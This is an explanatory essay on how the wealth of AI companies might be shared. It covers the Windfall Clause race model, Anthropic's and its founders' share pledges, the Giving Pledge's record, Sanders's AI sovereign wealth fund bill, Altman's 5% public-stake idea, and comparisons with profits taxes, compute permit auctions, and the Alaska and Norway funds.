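Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study this question with a mathematical model of companies racing to build very powerful AI. Each company has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so the company whose capability minus safety level is highest wins the race. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing.

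If there is no disaster, winning is worth 1 to a company, and seeing a rival win is worth 1 − *e*. When the companies know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, its safety level is

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

A leader with a small lead takes more risks, and so does one that hates the thought of losing. Under the clause, the winner donates a fraction τ of the prize, and every company values a donated dollar at 1 − *d*. The race then goes as if *e* had shrunk to

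e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

Losing is less bad because some of the winner's money goes to causes that the losers also value. The table shows the results for Δ = 0.2, *e* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2.

| Share of the prize donated | Chance of disaster | Value to the winner | Value to a loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 56% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 23% | 50% | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 65% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

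In this example, even the winner gains from the clause, because the lower risk of disaster more than makes up for the smaller prize. But O'Keefe's brackets take only 10% of profits from a company that earns 2% of world output, and 23% from one that earns 12%, so the donations would reduce the danger only modestly. In the model, companies that sign before they know who is ahead must promise the whole prize to guarantee safety.

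Bova and colleagues find that companies would often agree even to that. In their main example, which has two companies, each does better by signing as long as *d* is at most about 0.4. The race becomes more dangerous when there are more companies, when their capabilities are closer, or when they dislike losing more, and companies will then accept a clause whose causes they like less.

Companies often have even more reason to sign once they know who is ahead. The leader then gains from a suitably chosen clause if *d* is below 1 / (1 + *s*), where *s* is its safety level without a clause. In the example above, that limit is about 0.71. A leader so far ahead that it can be fully safe without a clause gains nothing from signing and would have to give away part of its prize.

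These results depend on the strong assumptions that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs and that the winner always pays. A company has a reason to keep the clause during the race because it makes the others more careful, but after winning, it has already had that benefit and would be richer if it refused to pay. The model also assumes that all the companies value the donations equally. If the winner controlled the donations and valued them as much as its own money, and the losers disliked them as much as the winner's other profits, the clause would have no effect on safety.

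It would be hard to get every competitor to sign, since a company in another country could refuse and offer its investors a slightly higher return. O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest that signatories could donate shares and sell new investors preferred shares with a stronger claim to windfall profits. The preferred shares would help signatories raise money but leave less for the public.

### Has any company signed?

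No AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. *Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause* introduced a project to examine how the contract would work under the laws of England, India, Israel, Canada, Singapore, Ireland and the British Virgin Islands, but its author shelved the project in 2023 to do other research.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since made their own plans to share their wealth. Anthropic, for example, has promised 5% of its shares to a fund inside the company. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* that in October the companies had still not decided how such plans would work or who would choose the beneficiaries.

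OpenAI's old cap was similar to a Windfall Clause. The nearest surviving equivalent is the warrant that the OpenAI Foundation received when it gave up its claim above the cap. The warrant is legally binding and depends on OpenAI's share price, so the company cannot avoid it by reporting a low profit.

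## What are promises to give AI wealth away worth?

Anthropic, its founders and its employees have promised to give away nearly a fifth of the company's shares. At November's offering price, those shares were worth about $250 billion. Very little of that money has reached anyone yet, and the largest part depends on seven people keeping their promises.

### Three separate promises

In October 2026 Anthropic promised shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and mentions AI's effect on workers as one problem it could address. The fund holds 846.8 million shares, which was 5% of the fully diluted total on 30 June. Anthropic sold shares in November, which cut the fund's stake to about 4.6%.

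Employees can also pledge their own stock, and about half of them do. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee, and one for each pledged by a newer employee. If a longer-serving employee pledges 50,000 shares, worth $4.15 million at $83 each, Anthropic adds 150,000 shares and charities receive $16.6 million in total.

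TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, valued at $95 a share, and that the company would add another $53 billion in matching shares. That averages 2.3 matching shares for each one pledged, so roughly two thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the higher matching rate. Weinberg points out in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that other shareholders bear the cost. The matching shares amount to about 3% of the company.

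Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their personal stakes, or about 1.35 billion shares. Dario Amodei's reason is that AI could cause "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*).

| | Public Benefit Fund | Employees' pledges and the match | Founders' pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
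| Value at $83 a share | $70 billion | $66 billion | $112 billion |
| Legal force | Anthropic has transferred the shares, but to a company it owns | Employees describe their pledges as binding | None; the founders can withdraw |
| When money could move | Anthropic has given no timetable | Mostly from spring 2027 | Partly from May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Who chooses the recipients | Anthropic has not said | Each employee | Each founder |

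Together these come to about 3 billion shares, or 18% of the June total. That is close to the "roughly 20%" Anthropic gave in ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

### What a change in the share price does

All three promises are to give stock, so a $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes their total value by about $3 billion. The table leaves out any extra shares the fund might receive.

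| Share price | Fund | Employees and match | Founders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $41.50 (half the offering price) | $35 billion | $33 billion | $56 billion | $124 billion |
| $83 (offering price) | $70 billion | $66 billion | $112 billion | $248 billion |
| $87.64 (close on 23 November) | $74 billion | $70 billion | $118 billion | $262 billion |
| $124.50 | $105 billion | $100 billion | $168 billion | $373 billion |

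In October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the founders' pledge at $79.4 billion, using the $58.90 a share that private investors had last paid. A month later the pledge was worth $112 billion, although the founders had not promised any more shares. The share price also fell from $97.17 at the close of the first day of trading to $87.64 two trading days later, which reduced the value of the three promises by nearly $29 billion.

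These figures also overstate how much cash the shares would raise. There are more than two and a half times as many promised shares as the public bought in November, and selling them all at once would push the price down. If the recipients sold 5% of them each year at $83, they would raise about $12 billion a year, or 2% of the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025.

### When does the fund get more shares?

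Anthropic's board may give the fund another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offering price, so the board could make the next grant at $124.50 a share, 42% above the price on 23 November. Two percent of the company would then be about 370 million shares, worth $46 billion.

The shareholders would still keep most of their gain. If the price rose from $83 to $124.50 and the fund then gave away new shares equal to 2% of the company, each existing share would lose about $2.50 of its $41.50 gain, or 6%.

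Anthropic has not explained how it will measure later rises. Each step could be 50% of the original baseline or 50% of the previous trigger.

| Extra 2% | Share price, if each step is 50% of the baseline | Share price, if each step is 50% above the last trigger |
|---|---|---|
| First | $124.50 | $124.50 |
| Second | $166.00 | $186.75 |
| Third | $207.50 | $280.13 |
| Fourth | $249.00 | $420.19 |

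The difference becomes very large if Anthropic does extremely well. If the share price rose tenfold, to $830, the first method would give the fund 18 increases and about 41% of the company, while the second would give it five increases and about 15%. At that price, the difference would be worth about $4 trillion.

The triggers also depend on whether "value" means the share price or the combined price of all the shares. If Anthropic issued 2 billion more shares to pay for computing power, the whole company would be worth 50% more than at the offering once the share price reached about $112. Anthropic has not said how long the value must stay above a trigger. The stock opened at $111.50 on its first day and closed more than $14 lower, so a brief spike could determine whether a trigger is met.

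Even with clear answers to these questions, the board could decline to add any shares, whereas OpenAI has to honour its Foundation's warrant.

### Could anyone enforce these promises?

Anthropic wholly owns the Public Benefit Fund, so nobody outside the company gains a right to shares put into the fund until it gives them away. An independent charity that owned the same shares could refuse to return them to Anthropic.

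Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund or who would receive its money. A month later, Canelakes found no timetable for payments. Anthropic says it will publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months, along with a report on its public benefit work.

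The fund is a limited liability company, which has to disclose less than a charitable foundation. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that payments outside conventional charity could make the public benefit harder to assess. For instance, the fund might pay to retrain workers to use Claude. That could help the workers but would also help Anthropic find customers, and an outsider would struggle to tell which purpose the payment mainly served.

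The employees' pledges look firmest. Staff who have discussed the scheme in public describe their pledges as legally binding and limited to registered charities, so an employee who changes their mind after getting rich can't simply keep the shares.

Anthropic's founders can revoke their pledges to give their wealth away. The company's prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open. If each founder had a 3% chance each year of abandoning the pledge, a given founder's pledge would have a 74% chance of surviving ten years and a 54% chance of surviving twenty. A pledge is therefore worth much more if the founder gives the shares away early.

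The founders have little reason to delay giving for fear of losing control, since they can give away nearly all their stock and keep their majority in general votes. Amodei has already given 4.6 million shares, worth about $380 million at the offering price, to charitable accounts and still votes them, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Once all seven founders are free to transfer their stock, they could give away most of it in the same way.

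Founders who expect the share price to rise, or who don't yet know which problems AI will make most urgent, have reasonable grounds to delay grants to charities. But those reasons don't justify keeping the right to cancel the gift, because a founder can transfer the shares irrevocably now and choose the recipients later.

### Lockups and donor-advised funds

A lockup is an agreement not to sell shares for a set period after a public offering. It keeps insiders from selling large numbers of shares before new investors have settled on a price. Most Anthropic holders are under a lockup of up to 180 days. It runs to mid-May 2027 but could end sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter results. The founders' lockup lasts up to 365 days, although they can sell some shares after about 180. Many employees also can't give away most of their shares before spring.

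When the lockup ends, employees and charities may all want to sell in the same few weeks. If that lowers the price by a fifth, the charities' shares lose a fifth of their value.

Once the shares are free of restrictions, many donors will put them into a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity. The charity becomes the legal owner of whatever the donor puts in. The donor gets the tax deduction immediately and later recommends which charities should receive the money. The sponsor almost always follows the recommendation. American law sets no deadline for these grants and no minimum amount per year.

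If an account starts with $10 million, earns 7% a year and grants out 3% of its balance each year, then after ten years charities have received about $3.6 million and the account holds $14.8 million. Most donors give the money away faster than that. American donor-advised funds as a whole pay out more than a fifth of their assets in a typical year, though some accounts pay out nothing for years.

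The accounts do help people who become rich suddenly. Someone whose shares are now worth $20 million may not know which malaria charity is best, but they can make the gift irrevocable immediately and spend two years finding out. Kumar Garg, who runs the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, told ABC News that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" (*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026). A fixed deadline of, say, ten years would give donors enough time to learn and still guarantee that charities got the money.

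Anthropic itself used a donor-advised fund in November, when it pledged $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits through 2027. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a homeless shelter and two other local groups.

### Promises at other AI companies

Other AI companies' leaders have also promised to give away large fortunes. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed the Giving Pledge in 2024. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the pledge in 2010 for billionaires willing to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Signers state their intent publicly but do not enter into a contract.

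OpenAI's staff had to wait longer than Anthropic's for a way to donate their equity. Shareholders in a private company usually need its permission to transfer stock, and OpenAI withheld that permission for years. *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* (Field, 2025) reports that the company relented in November 2025, after current and former employees had grown frustrated. The OpenAI Foundation's grants are separate from employees' donations.

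Elon Musk signed the Giving Pledge in 2012. Fortune reported in November 2026 that his foundation had $16 billion and that most of its giving in 2025 went to another of his own nonprofits. His SpaceX stake alone was worth more than $900 billion that summer, so the foundation's $16 billion was less than 2% of the value of that stake.

Mark Zuckerberg's promise is the closest match to Anthropic's. In 2015 he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, said they would give away 99% of their Facebook shares over their lifetimes, mostly through an LLC they control. They chose an LLC because it can spend money in more ways than a foundation can, which is the same reason Anthropic gives. A decade later, Zuckerberg and the entities he controls still held about 13.5% of the company. He has not broken his promise, because he has the rest of his life to keep it, but it is hard to hold anyone to a promise with such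 a distant deadline.

Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year to intended philanthropy, which is money that people plan to give but may not end up giving.

### How earlier pledges turned out

In 2025, the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning American think tank, checked the Giving Pledge's record. It found that of the 57 American individuals and couples who signed in the first year, 32 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 283%, or 166% after inflation. The institute judged that only one living couple from that group, Laura and John Arnold, had already given away half their wealth. Among 22 signatories who had died, it counted eight who had met the target.

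The living signatories can still give the money away in their wills, so it is too early to say they have failed. The results for the 22 who died are better evidence, although the group is small. Counting gifts to the signatories' own foundations also makes the results look better, since those foundations may take decades to spend the money.

Many signatories fell behind because their fortunes grew faster than their giving. Suppose someone has a $20 billion fortune that grows 10% a year, and they give away $1 billion at the end of each year. After ten years they have donated $10 billion, more than almost anyone in history, and still have about $36 billion.

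The Anthropic founders' pledge partly avoids this problem because they promised a share of their stock. If the price doubles, the value of the gift doubles too. Outsiders will also be able to check some of the founders' progress, because directors and senior officers of a listed company have to report gifts of its shares.

A few donors have shown that billionaires can give their money away quickly if they want to. MacKenzie Scott, who received a large block of Amazon stock in her divorce, had given away more than $25 billion by the end of 2025, mostly as grants that charities could use however they liked. Chuck Feeney, who made his money in duty-free shops, gave away about $8 billion and closed his foundation in 2020, three years before he died.

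The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". He still sees reason to expect more from AI's new donors, because they believe their technology brings both extreme danger and great promise. People who think the next ten years will be decisive ought to be in more of a hurry to give than Rockefeller was. But the same belief could persuade founders to keep their shares because they think controlling the technology matters more than any grant.

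### The case for giving, and against relying on it

Donors can act without waiting for a legislature. If AI put many people out of work next year, the Public Benefit Fund could start sending them money within weeks, while Congress might take years to agree on who should pay. Donors can also help people abroad whom American voters have little reason to put first. The philosopher Peter Singer calls the coming donations a "once-in-a-lifetime" opportunity to reduce extreme poverty.

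Giving can also serve as an experiment. In June, Anthropic committed $150 million to Claude Corps, which pays early-career workers to help nonprofits use AI. Daniela Amodei told Fortune (2026) that she hoped others, "whether that's public or private", would learn from it and build on it. Governments could copy what worked without paying for the failures. Anthropic also gives the host organisations free credits to use Claude, so the programme also markets its product.

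Even a large fund is small compared with what a government can spend. If the Public Benefit Fund spent 5% of its offering-price value each year, it could spend about $3.5 billion annually, enough to give one million displaced workers $3,500 each or every American about $10. Dario Amodei doesn't present private giving as a substitute for government action. According to Fortune (2026), he has suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" or higher capital gains taxes could pay for a universal basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers.

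A more basic objection is that a few hundred rich people would decide which public problems matter. Some Anthropic staff may fund global health or animal welfare, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says at least one founder will donate to a federal savings programme for children. These may all be good causes, but a displaced truck driver has no say in whether any of the money goes to displaced truck drivers, and can't vote the donors out. This matters less when donors pay for things governments neglect than when they take over decisions governments would otherwise make.

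*Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) places the announcement in the context of an increasingly negative public reaction to AI. Companies that have already won goodwill by announcing a gift have less reason to pay it quickly.

Taxpayers also cover part of the cost. Suppose someone in the top federal tax bracket owns $1 million of stock that cost almost nothing. If they sold it, they would pay 23.8% in federal tax and keep $762,000. If they give it to a public charity, they avoid that tax and can save up to another $350,000 by deducting the gift from their income. The gift therefore costs them about $412,000, and the government gives up the other $588,000.

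The founders would get a smaller subsidy per dollar, because donors can generally deduct gifts of stock only up to 30% of their income each year and can carry the rest forward for only five years. Each founder's pledge is worth about $16 billion, so most of the deduction would probably go unused. Together, they would still avoid up to $27 billion in capital gains tax on the full $112 billion. The government would lose less than that, because a founder who held the shares until death would never have paid the tax. Subsidising these gifts makes sense if the charities do more good with the money than the government would, but voters cannot check this before the donors choose the charities.

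Charities that come to rely on Anthropic's stock also take on a large risk. A nonprofit that hires 200 people because of pledged shares valued at $88 each might have to dismiss half of them if the price fell to $44. Other AI donors would probably cut back at the same time. For groups that study AI's dangers, a successful campaign for stricter rules could itself reduce the value of the shares that fund their salaries.

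Charities can avoid most of this risk by treating pledges as worth nothing until the shares arrive, then selling the shares immediately. The Public Benefit Fund has more reason to keep some of its stock. If AI replaces many workers, Anthropic will probably be worth more, so the fund would have more money when those workers needed it. A malaria charity lacks this reason, because its patients need the same treatment whatever the share price.

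## Should the public own part of AI companies, or tax them?

Donors decide how much of their AI wealth to give away and who gets it. A government can instead take some of an AI company's shares or tax its profits. Either way, the public receives part of the profits, but shares may also carry votes, and they are worth something before the company makes any profit.

### Sanders's tax paid in shares

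In June 2026 U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the largest AI companies give half their stock to a public wealth fund. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Nvidia would therefore have to give stock, along with OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies with other businesses, such as Microsoft and Google, would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, and only the new AI companies would give up stock.

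American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* notes that companies would have to pay with newly issued stock, so investors would keep all their shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury and receive no money for them. Someone who owned 10% of the company before would then own 5%.

The tax would apply again whenever a company issued more stock, including stock for employees, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. Suppose the fund and private investors each own half of a company worth $200 billion, and the company raises another $20 billion by selling shares. The company is now worth $220 billion, and the fund's half is worth $110 billion because the company had to give it one share for every share sold. The new investors' shares are worth the $20 billion they paid, which leaves the earlier private investors with $90 billion instead of $100 billion. The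 fund would therefore gain half of any money a company raised, at the expense of the earlier private investors. It would have gained about $59 billion from the $117.6 billion that Anthropic raised in November.

The fund would receive half of every share class, including classes with special voting rights. If SpaceX split off its AI business and kept the same classes, Elon Musk's share of the votes in the new company would fall from 86% to 43%. At Anthropic, the bill would apparently create a second Class T share, so the fund and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would split the power to elect most of the directors. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any proposal that needed a majority, but it would need other shareholders' support to pass one.

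A seven-member commission would cast these votes. The president would choose its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party. Members could not own AI stock or work for an AI company for five years after leaving, a restriction that Anthropic's trustees don't face. Directors chosen by the commission could put workers or public safety ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

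*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. It also says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses if they fell in value. But the fund would own half of each company, so it would bear half of any fall. The claim is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares.

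As of August, the bill had one sponsor and had seen no action since the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, Sanders will have to introduce it again.

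### Trump's remarks and Altman's 5%

President Trump also likes the idea of a public stake, but he has talked about voluntary deals. On 5 June 2026 he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would make the public a partner of the companies (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also said such a partnership "would be a beautiful thing", according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

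Trump's advisers disagreed about where the shares should go. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Microsoft and Meta executives were unenthusiastic about the idea. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that by July the White House had published no details.

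Sam Altman first suggested a government stake to the administration in early 2025. By early June 2026, news outlets were reporting his proposal that OpenAI donate shares to the government. In July, the Financial Times reported that he wanted every leading American AI developer to give 5% of its equity to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values OpenAI's 5% at about $42.6 billion. No other developer had said it would join. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary and says a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

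The plan resembles one that Altman published in 2021 in *Moore's Law for Everything*, but it is much smaller. Under the 2021 plan, an American Equity Fund would collect 2.5% of the value of large companies in shares and 2.5% of the value of private land in cash every year, and every adult citizen would receive money and shares from it. The companies would have handed over nearly 5% of their stock after two years and about 22% after ten. The 2026 plan calls for 5% once and has no land tax.

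### What would each American receive?

Suppose an AI company is worth $1.5 trillion and the United States has 342 million residents. The table shows what each resident would receive if the public's shares paid out 5% of their value each year, as Sanders assumes, or 1%.

| Public stake | Value of the stake per resident | Yearly dividend at a 5% payout | Yearly dividend at a 1% payout |
|---|---|---|---|
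| 5% | $219 | $11 | $2 |
| 50% | $2,193 | $110 | $22 |

The 5% payout would be difficult to reach. A company normally can't pay a dividend to only one holder of a share class, so the company would have to distribute $75 billion a year in total. Anthropic, which was worth about $1.4 trillion at its public offering, had annualised revenue of $67.8 billion in the third quarter and plans to pay no dividends.

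Sanders's bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares. He told reporters that the payments would come from the companies' dividends, but conceded that many AI firms are not profitable. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor that he expected no normal dividends "for a very long time". Unless Congress found the money elsewhere, the first $1,000 cheques could be many years away.

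### Four ways to collect the money

A tax on profits raises cash without changing who owns the company. The federal rate is 21%, so the government already receives 21 cents of each dollar of taxable profit, much as if it owned non-voting shares. Shareholders keep the other 79 cents after federal tax, and 5% of that is about 4 cents. If a company eventually paid out all its profits, the 5% public stake Altman proposed would bring in roughly as much as raising the company's tax rate from 21% to 25%. The 50% stake Sanders proposed would match a rate of about 60%.

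A stock tax would give the public valuable shares right away, with a claim on profits many years ahead. A tax on profits could take longer to raise much money, because American companies can deduct past losses from up to 80% of a later year's taxable income. If OpenAI made a $20 billion profit in 2030 and had enough old losses, it would pay tax on only $4 billion and owe $840 million.

Capital gains tax brings in nothing until investors sell their shares, and pension funds and most foreign investors are exempt. A higher rate would raise more from founders who sell, but it would also encourage founders to keep their shares. Congress could remove much of that incentive by taxing gains at death.

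A government could also auction permits to use large amounts of computing power. Suppose five companies expect to earn $10 billion, $8 billion, $6 billion, $4 billion and $2 billion from one more large training run. If the government sells three permits at the highest losing bid, each costs $4 billion and the auction raises $12 billion. The companies pay before they know whether their models will make money. If the government offered five permits, the price would fall to zero, so the auction raises money only if it also limits how much AI companies can do. The United States has raised more than $200 billion by auctioning radio spectrum since 1994, but computing permits would be easier to avoid, because a company can move a training run abroad and can't move American spectrum.

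| | Who pays | When the money arrives | Does control move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax paid in stock | Existing shareholders, through dilution | Shares immediately, cash when the company pays dividends or the fund sells | Yes, if the shares carry votes |
| Profits tax | Mostly shareholders | After the company becomes profitable and uses up its old losses | No |
| Capital gains tax | Taxable investors who sell | When they sell | No |
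| Auctioned compute permits | Companies that train or run large models, and perhaps their customers | At the auction | Votes stay the same, but the government limits the amount of computing |

A profits tax is a simpler way to raise money than a public stake, and it doesn't depend on a company's dividend policy. A stake makes more sense if voters want a say in what the companies do, or doubt that a future Congress would tax them.

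### When could a profits tax replace lost wages?

Whether a tax on AI profits could compensate displaced workers depends on how much competition AI companies face. Suppose a worker earns *w* a year, AI can do the same job at a cost of *c*, and the worker's next job pays *r*. The employer pays the AI company a price *p*, which must be no more than *w*. The AI company's profit is *p* − *c* and the worker's loss is *w* − *r*, so a tax on the profit can fully compensate the worker if its rate is at least

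(w − r) / (p − c).

If the job paid $60,000, the next one pays $40,000 and the AI costs $10,000 to run, the worker loses $20,000 a year.

| Price of the AI | AI company's profit | Employer's saving | Tax rate that fully compensates the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $50,000 | $0 | 40% |
| $40,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | 67% |
| $30,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | 100% |
| $20,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | Even 100% is too little |

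A monopolist can charge nearly the whole wage, so it has enough profit to cover the worker's loss. As competition lowers the price, more of the gain goes to employers and then to their customers, and a tax on AI companies can't collect it. The total gain is $50,000 in every row, so the government could still compensate the worker by taxing employers' profits or consumers' spending.

If the worker couldn't find another job, they would lose $60,000, and even a monopolist's profit of at most $50,000 would be too small to compensate them. More generally, a tax on the monopolist can compensate the worker only if *c* is no more than *r*, unless the AI does the job better than the worker did. The example also leaves out the cost of training the model, and a 100% tax would give the company no reason to train another one.

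Aran Nayebi (2025) asks a similar question about a whole economy in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income in an AI-Automated Economy*. In his model, AI creates no new jobs and the government uses its share of AI profits to pay everyone a basic income costing 11% of national output. If the government took 15% of the profits, AI would have to be about five or six times as productive as existing automation to cover this, but three times would be enough if it took 33%. Competition raises the required productivity, for the same reason as in the table.

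In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood find that when wages shrink, taxes on consumption could at first be the main source of revenue. This fits the bottom row of the table, where most of the gain has reached employers and customers. If AI systems later used a growing share of the economy's resources themselves, human consumption would become too small a tax base, and Korinek and Lockwood would tax the systems directly.

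### Owning capital or receiving its income

A government can give people shares in AI companies, or it can leave the ownership unchanged and give them some of the income. Suppose the companies are worth $10 trillion and pay $500 billion a year in dividends. If half the shares were divided equally among all Americans, each person would have stock worth about $14,600 and receive about $730 a year in dividends. A 50% tax on the dividends could fund the same yearly payment, but nobody would receive any stock.

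If investors learned that profits would double, people who owned stock would become richer at once and could sell some of it to retrain or move house. People who received only the income would have to wait for the larger payments. They would also depend on each new Congress to continue the payments, whereas a government could take back shares in personal accounts only by seizing private property.

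But people who can sell their shares may not own them for long. If a tenth of the remaining owners sold each year, only 35% would still have their shares after ten years. In Russia's privatisation of 1992 to 1994, every citizen received a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs quickly for cash, and managers and traders built up large stakes. Accounts that pay dividends but can't be emptied for some years would slow such sales, though people who badly needed the money would have to wait. Axios reports that Anthropic has supported universal capital accounts that give priority to people whose jobs are exposed to AI.

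Shares in today's AI companies also give the public no claim on companies founded later. If a new company took most of OpenAI's customers, the public's OpenAI stock would fall in value, while a profits tax would automatically apply to the new company. Sanders's bill deals with this by taxing each company when it grows large enough.

A public wealth fund is a compromise between the two approaches, because the public owns the shares collectively and nobody can sell their part. The economist James Meade went further in *Agathotopia* (1989), suggesting that the state should own about half of a country's capital and pay the income to citizens, but leave private managers in charge. Sanders would take the same fraction, but with voting rights.

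### Alaska and Norway

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill. The fund has over $89 billion, according to Sanders's summary of the bill. About 740,000 people live in Alaska, so the 2025 dividend cost less than 1% of the fund. A formula in state law would have paid much more, but since 2016 the state's politicians have paid less and used the money for public services. Alaska's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that this was legal.

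Sanders's $1,000 estimate assumes that the whole 5% goes to direct payments, but his bill doesn't guarantee this. Congress could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead, and Alaska's history suggests that it would be tempted to. Those may be good uses of the money.

The payments don't seem to have made Alaskans stop working. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends before the dividend began. They found no effect on overall employment, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. A payment large enough to live on might have a bigger effect.

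Norway both taxes its oil companies and owns part of the industry. It takes 78% of profits from oil production, holds direct stakes in many fields and owns about two thirds of the oil company Equinor. The surplus goes into a fund worth about $2 trillion in 2025, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. The government aims to spend no more than about 3% of the fund a year on average, and this money pays for public services rather than cheques to citizens.

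Norway's fund buys only foreign assets, so its income doesn't depend on Norway's economy. It spreads its money across thousands of companies and generally may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any of them. An American AI fund would own half of each of a few dozen companies in related businesses. If AI shares lost half their value, the American fund would shrink from $7 trillion to $3.5 trillion, and the yearly payout would be calculated from the smaller amount.

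Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out a more basic difference in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders replies that AI also comes from a public resource, because companies trained it on humanity's books, art, code and conversations. That is a reasonable argument for some payment, but it doesn't explain why the figure should be 50%. His plan would also give a novelist whose books were in the training data no more than anyone else.

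### Can the government regulate a company it owns?

A government that owns AI stock loses money when it restricts AI companies. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. If the government had owned 5% of OpenAI and the delay had cut the company's value by a tenth, the public stake would have lost about $4.3 billion. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that a stake would also give the government a reason to help these companies grow.

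This conflict already exists to some extent, because the government taxes the companies' profits and their employees' pay. The $4.3 billion is also less than 0.1% of yearly federal spending. Political pressure could be stronger than financial pressure, since a president who had promised every household an AI dividend would not want to announce just before an election that it had fallen.

Some observers suspect that companies want the conflict. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the 5% plan looked like a "political move" to gain favour with the administration. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman 2026) suggests that the two companies may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their trouble making a profit. Such motives wouldn't make the shares less valuable to the public, but they are a reason for the government to be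 careful about what it gives in return.

Non-voting shares and a manager independent of the regulators would reduce the conflict. Sanders wants voting shares because he sees the votes as a way to stop harmful uses of AI. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) similarly argues that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits. But a single commission would hold half the votes at every large American AI company. The bill forbids it from coordinating competitors, but that ban would be hard to enforce when the same seven people decide how to vote at every company. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* also raises the concern that a government shareholder would protect established companies from new ones.

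Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that a public stake would give the government a reason never to let the companies fail. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still pay for one with other money. Governments also bail out companies they don't own. The United States owned no part of General Motors before rescuing it in 2009, and lost more than $10 billion on the shares it received in return. The damage a failure would do to lenders, suppliers and customers probably matters more than who owns the company. A dividend that millions of voters expected every year would add to the pressure for a bailout.

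### Would people still invest?

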